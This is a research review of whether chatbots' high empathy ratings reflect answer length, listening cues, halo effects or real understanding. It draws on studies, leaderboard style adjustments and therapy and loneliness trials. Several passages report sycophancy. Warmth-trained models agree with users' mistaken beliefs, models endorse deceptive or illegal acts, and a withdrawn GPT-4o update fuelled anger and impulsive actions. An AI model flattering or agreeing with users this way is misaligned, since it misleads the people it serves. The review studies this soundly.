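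Longer physician answers received higher ratings for empathy and quality but still scored below ChatGPT's. Raters preferred ChatGPT's answer 78.6 percent of the time overall, 71.4 percent when the physician's answer was longer than the median, and 62.0 percent when it was in the longest quarter.

Even the physicians' longest answers weren't very long, though Ayers and colleagues took this result as evidence that ChatGPT's lead held up against them. The longest quarter began just above 62 words and, given the overall average of 52, can't have averaged more than about 175 words, and probably averaged fewer. ChatGPT therefore still had the longer answer in most of these comparisons, yet its advantage over an even split had already shrunk by more than half. That drop could reflect length itself or the greater care of physicians who wrote more.

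#### Shorter chatbot replies

A better test is to shorten the chatbot's replies. Soroudi, Gozali and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Provider and ChatGPT Responses to Breast Reconstruction Patient Questions*, had ChatGPT answer ten patients' questions both normally and briefly. Medical students rated the chatbot's replies, normal and brief combined, 2.9 out of 5 for empathy, and those from surgeons and other clinicians 2.0. According to Howcroft and colleagues, the brief replies alone did not score significantly higher than the clinicians' (P = .125).

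The published figures conflict, so this result doesn't establish that length made the difference. In Soroudi's earlier conference abstract, the brief replies have a clear and significant lead, but their averages are exactly the same as those for all chatbot replies together, which could be a copying error. The journal abstract gives no separate empathy score for brief replies, but it reports P = .128 for their accuracy. That is so close to the reviewers' .125 that they may have used the accuracy comparison by mistake. Even if they didn't, a study of ten questions can miss a large difference.

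In a larger test, *ChatGPT’s advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists* (Howe, Fay and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's answers to 50 social dilemmas with columnists' answers. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT gives better advice*, 404 participants judged which answer was more empathetic, balanced, complete and helpful, and which was better overall. Between about 70 and 85 percent favoured ChatGPT, depending on the quality being judged.

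ChatGPT's answers were longer, so the researchers repeated the survey with 401 people. This time, Howe wrote in The Conversation, they limited ChatGPT to about the length of the columnists' answers. Most participants still found its answers more empathetic, although The Decoder reports a slightly smaller lead. This is good evidence that length isn't the main cause of ChatGPT's lead when the human writers are professionals writing for publication, but it is weaker evidence for comparisons with hurried physicians on a forum.

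#### Longer human replies

Gueorguieva and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that length doesn't fully explain chatbots' high empathy scores, because their human writers wrote at least as much as the models. In *Patient perceptions of empathy in physician and artificial intelligence chatbot responses* (Chen, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025), 45 people with cancer rated replies to cancer questions from Reddit, and the longest chatbot replies weren't rated highest. The table also includes results from Ayers and colleagues. All three studies used 5-point scales, but their questions and raters differed, so scores are comparable only within a study.

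| Study and writer | Average words | Average empathy rating |
|---|---|---|
| **Ayers and colleagues** | | |
| Physicians | 52 | 2.15 |
| ChatGPT | 211 | 3.65 |
| **Chen and colleagues** | | |
| Physicians | 100 | 2.01 |
| Claude V1 | 192 | 3.35 |
| Claude V2 | 152 | 3.72 |
| Claude V2, prompted to reason about emotions | 187 | 4.11 |
| **Gueorguieva and colleagues** | | |
| People with psychology degrees | 234 | 3.71 |
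| GPT-4 Turbo | 234 | 4.18 |
| Llama 3.1 | 147 | 4.14 |
| Qwen2.5 | 166 | 4.20 |

Llama 3.1's replies were 37 percent shorter than the human ones and still scored 0.43 points higher. Claude V2 wrote 40 fewer words than Claude V1 and also scored higher. Chen and colleagues found that longer replies got higher ratings among those written by physicians and by Claude V1, but not among those written by either version of Claude V2.

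These results would be consistent if length mattered mainly for very short replies. A 30-word reply has little room to acknowledge a fear and explain what to do about it, while 150 words are enough for both and another 80 may add little. No one has tested this directly. The instructions also differed in the study by Gueorguieva and colleagues, where people were told to write as a close friend and the models as a peer supporter.

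The six exchanges that Ayers and colleagues summarized also suggest that length alone doesn't earn a high empathy score. All six chatbot answers were long. The two that expressed sympathy or called the person's worry understandable scored 4.67 and 4.33 for empathy. The other four averaged 3.25. One of these four, a detailed answer about pain and bleeding, got only 2.00, but another, about a head injury, scored 4.67, so six examples aren't enough to show that expressing sympathy raises the score.

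In *Empathy AI in healthcare* (2025), 30 people compared replies to nine scenarios and gave compassion scores of 4.1 out of 5 to ChatGPT and Claude and 2.6 to health professionals. Longer replies typically scored higher, but the study didn't vary length itself. Because each writer gave one reply per scenario, it can't separate the effect of length from that of other differences between the chatbots and the professionals.

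Chatbots have continued to write more than physicians. Burns, Bice and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*, found that in May 2025 ChatGPT averaged 477 words per answer and Gemini 889, compared with 194 for physicians. Most of the content from all three was emotionally neutral. The researchers collected no empathy ratings. The physicians worked on a website where patients pay for answers, and they wrote nearly four times as much as the volunteers on Reddit, so part of a chatbot's apparent advantage may depend on where researchers find their human replies.

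### What share belongs to the cues?

No one can yet give a defensible percentage for how much of the scores comes from listening cues, because none of these studies compared ratings of replies that differed only in those cues. We can roughly estimate how much is left for the cues to explain. The models' pooled lead over health professionals was 0.87 standard deviations, but they led by only about 0.4 over people with psychology degrees who had time to write and were told to be as empathic as they could.

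If the 0.4 also applied to medicine, around half of the chatbots' lead there would come from the brevity and haste of the human replies, and the other half from listening cues and content together. This estimate is rough because the studies used different questions, raters and models. It also depends on who wrote the human replies, since friends or experienced therapists might have done better than graduates hired online.

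The remaining half could still come mostly from content. In the study by Ruben and colleagues, the chatbot's leads on quality and empathy were about the same. When participants believed that a physician had written the answer, it led by 1.10 points on quality and 1.07 on empathy. If the cues had mainly made the chatbot seem more caring, its empathy lead should have been clearly larger. It was in the study by Ayers and colleagues, where health professionals' ratings gave the chatbot a lead of 1.50 points on empathy and 0.87 on quality. A halo effect could also have let a cue, or good advice, raise all the ratings.

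The results for Claude V2 are just as hard to separate into listening cues and better understanding. Prompts meant to make it reason about emotions raised its rating by 0.39 points. The prompts didn't change the underlying model, so they may only have added warmer phrases. But they could also have led it to identify the patient's fear before answering, which would count as better understanding.

The gap might come more from bad human replies than from anything chatbots do especially well. In *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, an article in the Association for Psychological Science's magazine, the psychologist Mark Thornton compares a chatbot's reply to the average of many people's guesses, which is usually better than most of the individual guesses because their errors cancel out. On this view, a model produces something close to an average of human support, without individual writers' bluntness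 and odd remarks. The article also notes that the result resembles what counsellors learn in active-listening workshops, so it may be hard to tell whether chatbots score well because they avoid mistakes or because they display listening cues.

Even if listening cues accounted for a large share of chatbots' empathy scores, the scores could still partly reflect understanding, because accurate paraphrases are cues too. Researchers could use Gueorguieva and colleagues' letter codes to separate paraphrases (P) from the more generic categories X and V. So far, Gueorguieva and colleagues have reported how often each occurs, but not how much each adds to a rating.

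## Do listening cues also raise ratings of helpfulness?

People choosing a chatbot usually care more about whether it helps than whether it seems empathic, so it matters whether listening cues also raise ratings of helpfulness. Sometimes they should, because the cues can lead to better advice. If an assistant tells the woman with the late project, "So you're worried he'll think you hid this from him", she can correct it if it has guessed wrong. But the cues could also create a halo effect, where users rate the assistant as more helpful because it seems empathic, even when its advice is no better.

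### The classic halo experiment

Ratings of a person's different qualities tend to rise and fall together, but Nisbett and Wilson (1977) pointed out in *The Halo Effect* that this doesn't prove a halo, because pleasant people might really be better looking on average. To demonstrate a halo, a researcher has to change how much people like someone while keeping that person's other qualities the same.

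Nisbett and Wilson filmed two seven-minute interviews with the same psychology instructor, a Belgian with a fairly strong accent in English. In one he was warm and said he enjoyed class discussion. In the other he was cold and said he set weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading. Each of 118 students watched one interview and rated how much they would like him as a teacher. His average rating was 5.48 out of 8 in the warm interview and 3.18 in the cold one.

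The students also rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent on a scale from extremely irritating to extremely appealing. Most of those who saw the warm version found his appearance appealing, and about half liked his accent. Most of those who saw the cold version found his appearance irritating, and the great majority found his accent irritating.

The instructor might have smiled more when he was acting warm, so Nisbett and Wilson showed the interviews without sound to another 34 students. These students rated his appearance and mannerisms almost equally in both versions, which suggests that what he said had changed how the first students saw him. The silent interviews can't show whether his accent differed between versions, and he may have spoken more harshly in the cold one.

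When asked, most students denied that how much they liked the instructor had affected their other ratings. Some who had seen the cold version even said that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less, when in fact disliking him had lowered their ratings of those traits. Asking raters whether a chatbot's kind tone swayed them is therefore a poor test for a halo effect.

Other experiments measured judgments closer to ratings of helpfulness. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1974 study by Landy and Sigall in which male students gave an essay higher marks if they thought an attractive woman had written it, especially if the essay was poor. In *When You're Hot, You're Hot!*, students led to expect a warm lecturer rated him a more effective teacher than students led to expect a cold one. The students marking the essay could judge it for themselves, as users can judge a chatbot's advice,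 but their impression of the writer still affected the mark.

### Is there a halo in ratings of chatbots?

Ruben and colleagues found that ratings of quality and trust correlated with ratings of empathy. A halo effect, in which the impression of empathy raises the other ratings, would produce this pattern. So would real differences in quality, since a writer who takes care over an answer will often make it both kinder and more useful.

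To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher could show the woman's question to two groups of raters. One group would see the reply "Tell him today and bring a new date", and the other would see the same reply after "That sounds really stressful". If the second group thought the advice itself was more likely to work, that would be a halo, because the advice is identical. A higher helpfulness rating alone wouldn't prove a halo, because some raters may count comfort as help. The researcher could then put the same mistake in both replies and check whether raters took fewer points off the kinder one.

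Giving raters a separate scale for accuracy may not be enough to keep style from influencing their ratings. *Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that evaluators preferred answers with factual errors to answers that were too short or had grammatical errors. The paper proposes scoring accuracy and other qualities separately, which significantly improved evaluations by language models but not those by crowd workers.

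Direct evidence on listening cues and helpfulness is scarce, because experiments with backchannels have mostly collected ratings of listening, rapport or empathy. The closest evidence is the 2019 Alexa study by Cohn and colleagues, which found higher overall ratings but combined "mhmm" with enthusiastic interjections.

Researchers have much more evidence on length, tone and agreement than on listening cues. That evidence shows that people's judgements of an answer can depend on more than the quality of its content. It supports the same conclusion about listening cues only by analogy, and it can't show how many points a validating phrase adds to a helpfulness rating.

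### How public rankings adjust for style

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now Arena, collects the best-known data on which chatbot answers people prefer. A user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Nobody tells voters what to value, so their votes are closer to ratings of overall helpfulness than of empathy.

Arena ranks models with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning the results of head-to-head contests into a strength for each competitor. LMSYS, the research group that ran the site at the time, extended it in 2024 to include the style of the answers:

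P(A beats B) = σ(strength gap + γ × style gap)

The strength gap is A's strength minus B's. The style gap is how much more of some feature, such as length, A's answer has than B's. Gamma (γ) is how strongly voters reward one unit of that feature. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x) turns the total into a probability.

Suppose two systems are equally strong, so the strength gap is 0. If A's answer has one more unit of style and γ is 0.5, then

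P(A beats B) = σ(0 + 0.5 × 1) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.5) ≈ 0.62

A gets 62 percent of the votes even though it is no better than B. In a ranking that did not adjust for style, those extra votes would count as evidence that A is stronger. On the usual Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, A would appear about 87 points stronger than B.

The analysts can estimate γ because each model's answers vary in length. If models win more often when their answers are longer than usual for them, the analysts attribute the extra wins to length. If each model always wrote answers of the same length, the analysts couldn't separate the effect of length from the model's strength, just as they can't separate the effect of listening cues from that of understanding when the two always rise together.

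#### What the analyses found

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adjusted for answer length and for the use of headers, bold text and lists. It measured the length gap as a share of the two answers' combined length, so answers of 40 and 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) have a gap of 20 ÷ 60, or 0.33, while answers of 520 and 500 tokens have a gap of 0.02. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025) also adjusted for emojis and tone. A language model sorted the tone of each chatbot's replies into five categories, from very negative to very positive.

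| Feature | γ in LMSYS's analysis | γ in LMArena's analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Emojis | Not included | −0.004 |
| Very positive tone | Not included | 0.029 |
| Positive tone | Not included | 0.015 |
| Neutral tone | Not included | −0.026 |
| Negative tone | Not included | −0.043 |
| Very negative tone | Not included | −0.003 |

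Length matters most in both analyses. If one unit is one standard deviation, as is usual when comparing different features, a γ of 0.249 would give the longer of two equally good answers about 56 percent of the votes. This small advantage changes the ranking when many models are close together. After LMSYS adjusted for length and formatting, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

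Tone had a smaller effect once the analysis controlled for length and formatting, but voters still favoured positive answers and marked down neutral ones. Models with expressive styles, such as Grok-3, dropped in the rankings. In the raw votes, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time, which overstates the effect of tone if the very positive answers were also longer or came from better models.

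Arena suggests that neutral answers may seem disengaged, and the same could be true of answers without listening cues. But the analysis's categories don't isolate those cues. One of its examples of a very positive answer, about an actor's dog, is full of emojis and ends with "Happy fact-hunting!" A supportive "that sounds hard" would probably count as positive too, but so would any friendly remark that has nothing to do with listening.

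Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models, found a similar preference for longer answers in its own ranking. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat service that sometimes interrupts users with two answers to compare. The answer on the left won 20 percent of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other and 67 percent of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Adjusting for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth.

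Scale AI also found that users preferred answers that took longer to load, and suggests that they subconsciously took the wait as a sign of more careful thinking. If so, they responded to a sign of effort much as people might respond to a sign of attention. Slower models may also have given better answers in ways that the analysis didn't measure.

The same uncertainty affects all of these estimates because nobody assigned length or tone at random. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which may make an answer both longer and better. Adjusting for length could then understate the answer's quality.

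#### Does any ranking adjust for validation or paraphrase?

Arena now routinely adjusts its rankings for style. Its *FAQ* lists this adjustment as a use of the Bradley–Terry model, and Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without it. According to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, the adjusted version was the default for text in October 2026. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the search default changed to unadjusted rankings in August 2025, because style affected those votes differently. In May 2026 Arena also began to correct votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons, because voters in those chats favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just been using.

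Neither Arena nor Scale AI appears to adjust for validation or paraphrase. Scale AI says tone can influence users, but it adjusts only for length, formatting and loading time. A model that learned to open every answer with "It's completely understandable that you feel this way" could therefore gain votes, and adjusting for length would remove only the gain that came from the extra words.

Adding validation to these rankings looks feasible, since language models can already label it. *Not What, But How* (Pawar, Masud and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label validation, empathy and other features in about 1.1 million chatbot replies. Two people checked a sample and agreed with 83 and 87 percent of the validation labels. Those figures may overstate how well the model detects validation, because if few replies contain it, a model that never detected any would also be right most of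 the time.

Paraphrase would be harder to adjust for. GPT-4 Turbo paraphrased in every reply that Gueorguieva and colleagues analysed, so there were none without a paraphrase to compare them with. The analysts would have to estimate γ from other models and assume that voters reward every model's paraphrases equally. They would also have to check whether each paraphrase was correct, because adjusting for correct ones would penalise a model for showing that it had understood.

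### Warmer models that make more errors

Making a chatbot warmer can make it less accurate, as Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) showed in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. A halo effect from warmth could therefore lead users to rate a less accurate chatbot above a more accurate one.

The researchers started with real conversations between people and chatbots, and rewrote the chatbots' replies to sound warmer while trying to keep the same content. The rewritten replies expressed more empathy and used more validating language, informal wording and words such as "we". The researchers then trained five models, including GPT-4o, on these replies and compared each model with its original version on questions with checkable answers.

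| Questions | Extra errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| **By subject** | |
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |
| **By what the user added to the question** | |
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A mistaken belief | 11.0 |
| A mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

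The original models were wrong on 4 to 35 percent of questions, depending on the task, so 7.4 points is a large increase. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but the averages for the four subjects are all below 10, so the range may refer to particular models or conditions.

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether something other than warmth could explain the errors. Training alone didn't seem to cause them, because three models that received similar training on cold, direct replies did about as well as their original versions or better. The warm models wrote shorter answers, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, but the increase in errors was still 7.0 points after adjusting for length. They did about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge, so a developer who relied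 on those tests would have missed most of the problem.

Adding an expression of sadness to a question widened the accuracy gap more than any other single addition. This especially matters for empathy ratings because a warm reply seems most appropriate when people say they are sad. If the woman with the late project wrote that she felt miserable and thought her contract protected her from dismissal, a warm model would be more likely than the original to agree with her, even if she was wrong.

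These experiments didn't test whether warmth raises ratings of helpfulness. People confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer, but Ibrahim and colleagues scored the answers for correctness and didn't ask users how helpful they were. The formula shows what could happen if voters reward warmth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the warm model's errors lower its strength by 0.2 and its tone raises it by 0.3. With a net gain of 0.1, it would get about 52 percent of the votes against its more accurate original.

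Listening cues such as validation were only part of what changed in training, so they may not have caused the errors. Adding "that sounds hard" to a finished answer wouldn't change its facts. The risk comes from changing the model that produces the answer. Ibrahim and colleagues also found signs of the same trade-off when they instructed models to be warmer without training them.

### Do users rate agreement as quality?

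Users sometimes rate an answer higher because it tells them they are right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. Across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did, including in cases involving deception or illegal acts.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. Their 2025 preprint covers two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. After using a sycophantic model, participants were more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its responses higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

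This is stronger evidence than a correlation between ratings, because the researchers controlled whether the AI was sycophantic. But the result isn't necessarily a halo effect. People who believe they are right will think an answer that agrees with them is correct, and may rate it highly for that reason alone. Ren and Schaumberg proposed a similar explanation for why people think listeners who agree with them listen better.

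Validation is close to agreement but not the same. "It's understandable that you dread telling your manager" accepts the woman's feelings, while "You were right not to tell him" endorses what she did. Cheng and colleagues studied endorsement, so their result applies to validation only if users hear it as endorsement. Some probably do, especially if the assistant never says that she should have told her manager sooner.

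OpenAI had already run into this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI said the update had made the model so eager to please that it validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and it concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Before the launch, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it seemed to like it.

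## Are listening cues a confound or a part of empathy?

If the woman with the late project feels heard because her assistant said "mm-hm" and restated her worry, some researchers would say she received empathy, while others would say the cues distorted the measurement. They disagree partly about what empathy is and partly about what a rating is for.

### The case for counting cues as empathy

A friend might understand exactly why a woman dreads talking to her manager, yet listen with a blank face and say nothing. She would get nothing from his understanding. Anyone who values empathy for what it does for people will therefore want to count its expression as part of it. A researcher who removed the nods, paraphrases and sympathetic phrases to isolate "real" empathy would end up measuring something else, such as skill at reading people.

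Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, describe a recipient-focused perspective, in which whether the person feels cared for, comforted or validated matters more than whether the source has feelings of its own. From this perspective, chatbots have advantages because they don't tire of listening and people can reach them from anywhere.

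The best evidence for this view comes from psychotherapy. *Therapist empathy and client outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018) pooled 82 samples with 6,138 clients and found a correlation of .28 between therapists' empathy and how well their clients did. Clients', observers' and therapists' impressions of empathy all predicted the outcome better than measures of empathic accuracy, which is how correctly a therapist reads the client's feelings. If being read correctly mattered more than seeming to be understood, accuracy would be expected to predict the outcome better. The comparison isn't conclusive, though, because accuracy is hard to measure and a noisy measure predicts less.

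The recipient's impression also seems to matter more than the listener's. In *Patients' and Clinicians' Perceptions of Clinician-Expressed Empathy in Advanced Cancer Consultations*, patients' anxiety, satisfaction and emotional well-being were associated with how they rated their clinician's empathy, but not with how clinicians rated their own. The two sets of ratings barely correlated (r = .12). However, patients supplied both the empathy ratings and the outcomes, so a patient in a good mood could have scored everything favourably.

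### The case for treating cues as a confound

A measure of understanding should be low when there is no understanding, but an Alexa program that processed no speech got a higher listening score when it said "hm" on a timer. Cues are much easier to add than understanding, so a company that trains its product to raise such scores may mostly add cues. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns of the same problem in studies of AI tools, where superficial fluency or verbosity can raise scores even if the skill being tested has not improved.

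Similar doubts apply to care. Wenger and colleagues summarise critics who argue that AI has no feelings to share and no motive to relieve anyone's suffering, so its expressions of empathy are fake and perhaps deceptive. People also fake attention, often successfully, but nobody counts pretending to listen as listening. Defining empathy as whatever makes someone feel heard would also mean counting flattery as empathy.

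Feeling understood can also do harm when the assistant hasn't understood. Suppose it missed that the woman's manager has already promised the client a date. She will repeat this if she can tell that the assistant missed it, but if a well-placed "mm-hm" reassures her, she won't, and she will get advice that doesn't account for the promised date.

### Three claims that a rating might support

Both arguments are sound, but they bear on different claims about the assistant, and the same empathy rating can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes that institutions account for the evidence behind each consequential claim about an AI system, including claims that its interface only implies. A spoken "mm-hm" makes such a claim, because it implies that the listener is following.

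| Claim | Role of a listening cue | Evidence against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| "Users felt heard" | Component | Users say they felt ignored or interrupted |
| "The system understood them" | Confound, unless producing the cue required understanding | The system gets facts wrong or answers a different problem |
| "Talking to it does them good" | Possible cause, to be studied | Users are no less lonely, anxious or stuck than a comparison group |

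When a study claims that users felt heard, a listening cue such as "mm-hm" is part of the listening they received. If the cue helped a user feel heard, then she did feel heard, and a researcher who removed its effect would be describing a different product. This holds only if the user gives the rating herself and the item asks how she felt, not whether the assistant showed signs of listening.

A listening cue produced on a timer is a confound when ratings are used to claim that the system understood users. A correct paraphrase is not a confound, because it depends on some understanding, but it can still inflate ratings if users take one correct sentence as proof that the system understood everything.

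Listening cues could make talking to the system better or worse for people. They might encourage someone to say what is really wrong, or to keep confiding in a poor adviser. In both cases the cue is a possible cause of the outcome rather than a confound, and a researcher has to measure its effect on something other than the rating.

### Adjusting away part of the real effect

A researcher who wants to know how much an assistant's understanding affects its ratings might adjust them for listening cues, much as Arena adjusts its rankings for length. This makes sense for an "mm-hm" produced on a timer. But a paraphrase such as "So you're worried he'll think you hid this from him" is one way the assistant shows the woman that it understands. Holding such paraphrases constant would measure how much understanding matters when the assistant can't use them to show it.

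Suppose, with invented numbers, that one more unit of understanding produces an extra accurate paraphrase in every second reply. Each accurate paraphrase adds 0.6 points to the rating, and understanding adds another 0.2 points through better advice. Then

total effect of understanding = 0.2 + (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.5 points

Adjusting for paraphrases is what statisticians call over-adjustment, and a researcher who did it would report an effect of 0.2 points and miss the other 0.3. If she also adjusted for the quality of the advice, she would find no effect, because users can detect understanding only through what the assistant says and does.

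The missing 0.3 points are the b × k of the rating equation (points per cue times extra cues per unit of understanding). Whether they should be credited to understanding depends on why cues and understanding rise together. If the company with the best model also happens to have a designer who adds more "mm-hm"s, the points those sounds add have nothing to do with understanding, and the researcher should remove them. If the model paraphrases accurately because it has understood, the points its paraphrases add are an effect of its understanding. The ratings could be identical in both cases, so the researcher needs to know how each system produces its cues.

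Adjustment can also fail because the data lacks the necessary comparisons. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a language model judges other models' answers, and *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) added a version that estimates the scores models would get if their answers were as long as a baseline model's. According to *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024), this estimate can be wrong if some kinds of answer never occur at the required length, and AlpacaEval doesn't check for that. A similar gap is almost unavoidable when adjusting for accurate paraphrases. There will be hardly any ratings of systems that misunderstood the woman but paraphrased her well, because they could do so only by luck.

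### Do higher empathy ratings go with better outcomes?

Researchers can also test a rating by its predictive validity, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes as whether a score predicts performance in real use. The therapists' correlation of .28 is respectable by this standard, although it means that empathy accounts for only about 8 percent of the variation in outcomes. Some of the correlation may come from clients rating their therapist as more empathic because they are getting better.

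The correlation doesn't extend to the cue on its own. *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2023) pooled research on empathic reflections, in which a therapist puts into words what the client seems to be saying or feeling. In 43 samples with 2,710 clients, therapists' use of reflections was almost unrelated to how much clients benefited (r = .02). The result was similar whether researchers looked at the client's next remark, the whole session or the end of therapy.

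These studies counted good and bad reflections alike. The paper illustrates the difference with a client called Paula. Near the end of her therapy, Paula says she has become more assertive but worries about going too far. Her therapist describes this as a healthy balance, and Paula agrees while both nod. In an earlier session, the therapist guesses wrongly at how Paula is criticising herself. Paula falls silent, sighs, waits almost nine seconds and says "no". A simple count would record one reflection in each case.

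The figure of .02 may be somewhat too low, because the researchers entered a zero whenever a study reported only that a result wasn't significant. Therapists may also reflect more often with clients who are stuck, which would hide a benefit. Even so, impressions of empathy predict how therapy turns out much better than the number of reflections does. Among human therapists, the impression probably depends partly on whether the reflections are accurate and what the therapist does when they aren't. A chatbot could earn the same rating with well-placed phrases alone, and there is no reason to expect the correlation of .28 to hold for it.

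#### A supportive chatbot against a stranger

A 2026 trial at the University of British Columbia compared a chatbot designed to be a good listener with an ordinary person. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks: texting another first-year student they didn't know, chatting with a bot called Sam, or writing a one-sentence journal entry. Sam was instructed to listen, validate feelings and check in on the student, and could remember earlier conversations.

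Students filled in a standard loneliness questionnaire before the trial and on day 15. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9 percent among those who texted a peer and by about 2 percent in each of the other groups. Sam reduced negative mood more than the journal did. Ruo-Ning Li, the lead author, compared the chatbot to a "digital painkiller" in an interview with Hepburn for *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?* The chat rooms stayed open for a week after the trial, and 33 percent of the human pairs carried on, compared with 14 percent of Sam's users and 3 percent of the journal writers.

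Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners, but this finding comes from GPT rather than the students. Li told Hepburn that her team had used GPT to score about 2,000 daily conversations for empathy and engagement. The scores measure displayed empathy as GPT judged it, so they can't show whether students felt better understood by Sam. They do show that a system can display more empathy than a stranger and still do less to reduce loneliness.

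The students expressed less empathy to Sam than to each other, and the researchers suspect that people need to give support as well as receive it. Other differences could matter just as much. The human pairs had met briefly in person before texting, as Petrova (2026) notes in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, and a fellow student can invite you to something. Most participants weren't very lonely to begin with, so the result may not apply to isolated people. The trial also had no version of Sam without the listening cues, so it can't show what effect the cues had.

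*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises another trial, in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games for 21 days. The trial likewise found no overall effect on loneliness. *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which regular users became less lonely when they gave up AI assistants for two weeks. Most of them had used AI mainly for everyday work, so its effect on loneliness may have little to do with how empathic it seems.

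#### Chatbots that helped

Chatbots have done better with depression. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reviewed 14 studies of chatbots that teach techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), such as questioning gloomy thoughts. All 14 reported short-term reductions in depressive symptoms. In the first randomised trial, students who used a chatbot called Woebot for two weeks improved about 0.44 standard deviations more than students who only received information. Anxiety didn't differ significantly between the two groups.

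Woebot's users got both a conversation and a set of exercises, while the comparison group got neither. The exercises may have caused most of the improvement, in which case a high empathy rating for Woebot would have accurately described users' experience without explaining why they improved. Or users may have kept up the exercises because the chatbot seemed to care.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) measured impressions and well-being in the same people. The researchers altered the internal activity of one language model to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". More relationship-seeking versions showed more personality, humour, simulated emotion and interest in the user. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four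 weeks.

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking versions compared with relationship-avoiding ones |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood and connected | 10.3 points higher |
| How engaging the model was | 7.4 points higher |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points higher |
| How likeable the model was | 5.4 points higher |
| How helpful the model was | 0.2 points higher, not significant |

The underlying model was the same throughout, so a change of manner was enough to make people feel considerably better understood. It didn't make them rate the model as more helpful, which is evidence against a halo effect across all ratings. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health. Kirk and colleagues varied much more than listening cues, so the 10.3 points can't be attributed to validation or paraphrase. The relationship-seeking versions led on engagement by 11 points in the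 first session but only 4 in the twentieth, so a rating after a single conversation would have overstated how much people liked them in the long run.

### The same reply under a different name

Empathy ratings also depend on who people think is listening. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants, in which AI wrote the replies but some participants believed that a person had. In the first study, participants described a recent emotional experience, waited 60 seconds and read a reply supposedly from an AI or from another participant. They rated the reply 0.34 standard deviations more empathic if they thought it came from a person. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025) repeated this study with a different model and 272 people in the final analysis,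 and found a difference of 0.47.

Since AI wrote the replies in both groups, the listening cues and the understanding behind them were the same on average, so the ratings must reflect something besides the text. Rubin and colleagues found that the label mattered mainly for replies that emphasised shared feeling and care. Zhao found a clear difference in ratings of those qualities and a smaller, non-significant one in ratings of understanding. People seem fairly willing to accept that a machine has understood their situation, but "I'm so sorry to hear that" means less to them if they believe nobody feels sorry.

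There are at least two explanations for why the source matters. The Association for Psychological Science article suggests that people value empathy partly for the effort behind it, since a friend who listens gives up time and energy and a chatbot doesn't. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) argues that people use empathy to predict how close and committed the other person is likely to be in future, and that they can't do this when empathy takes little effort or is automated. On either account, the woman who hears "that sounds hard" is partly judging whether someone is on her side.

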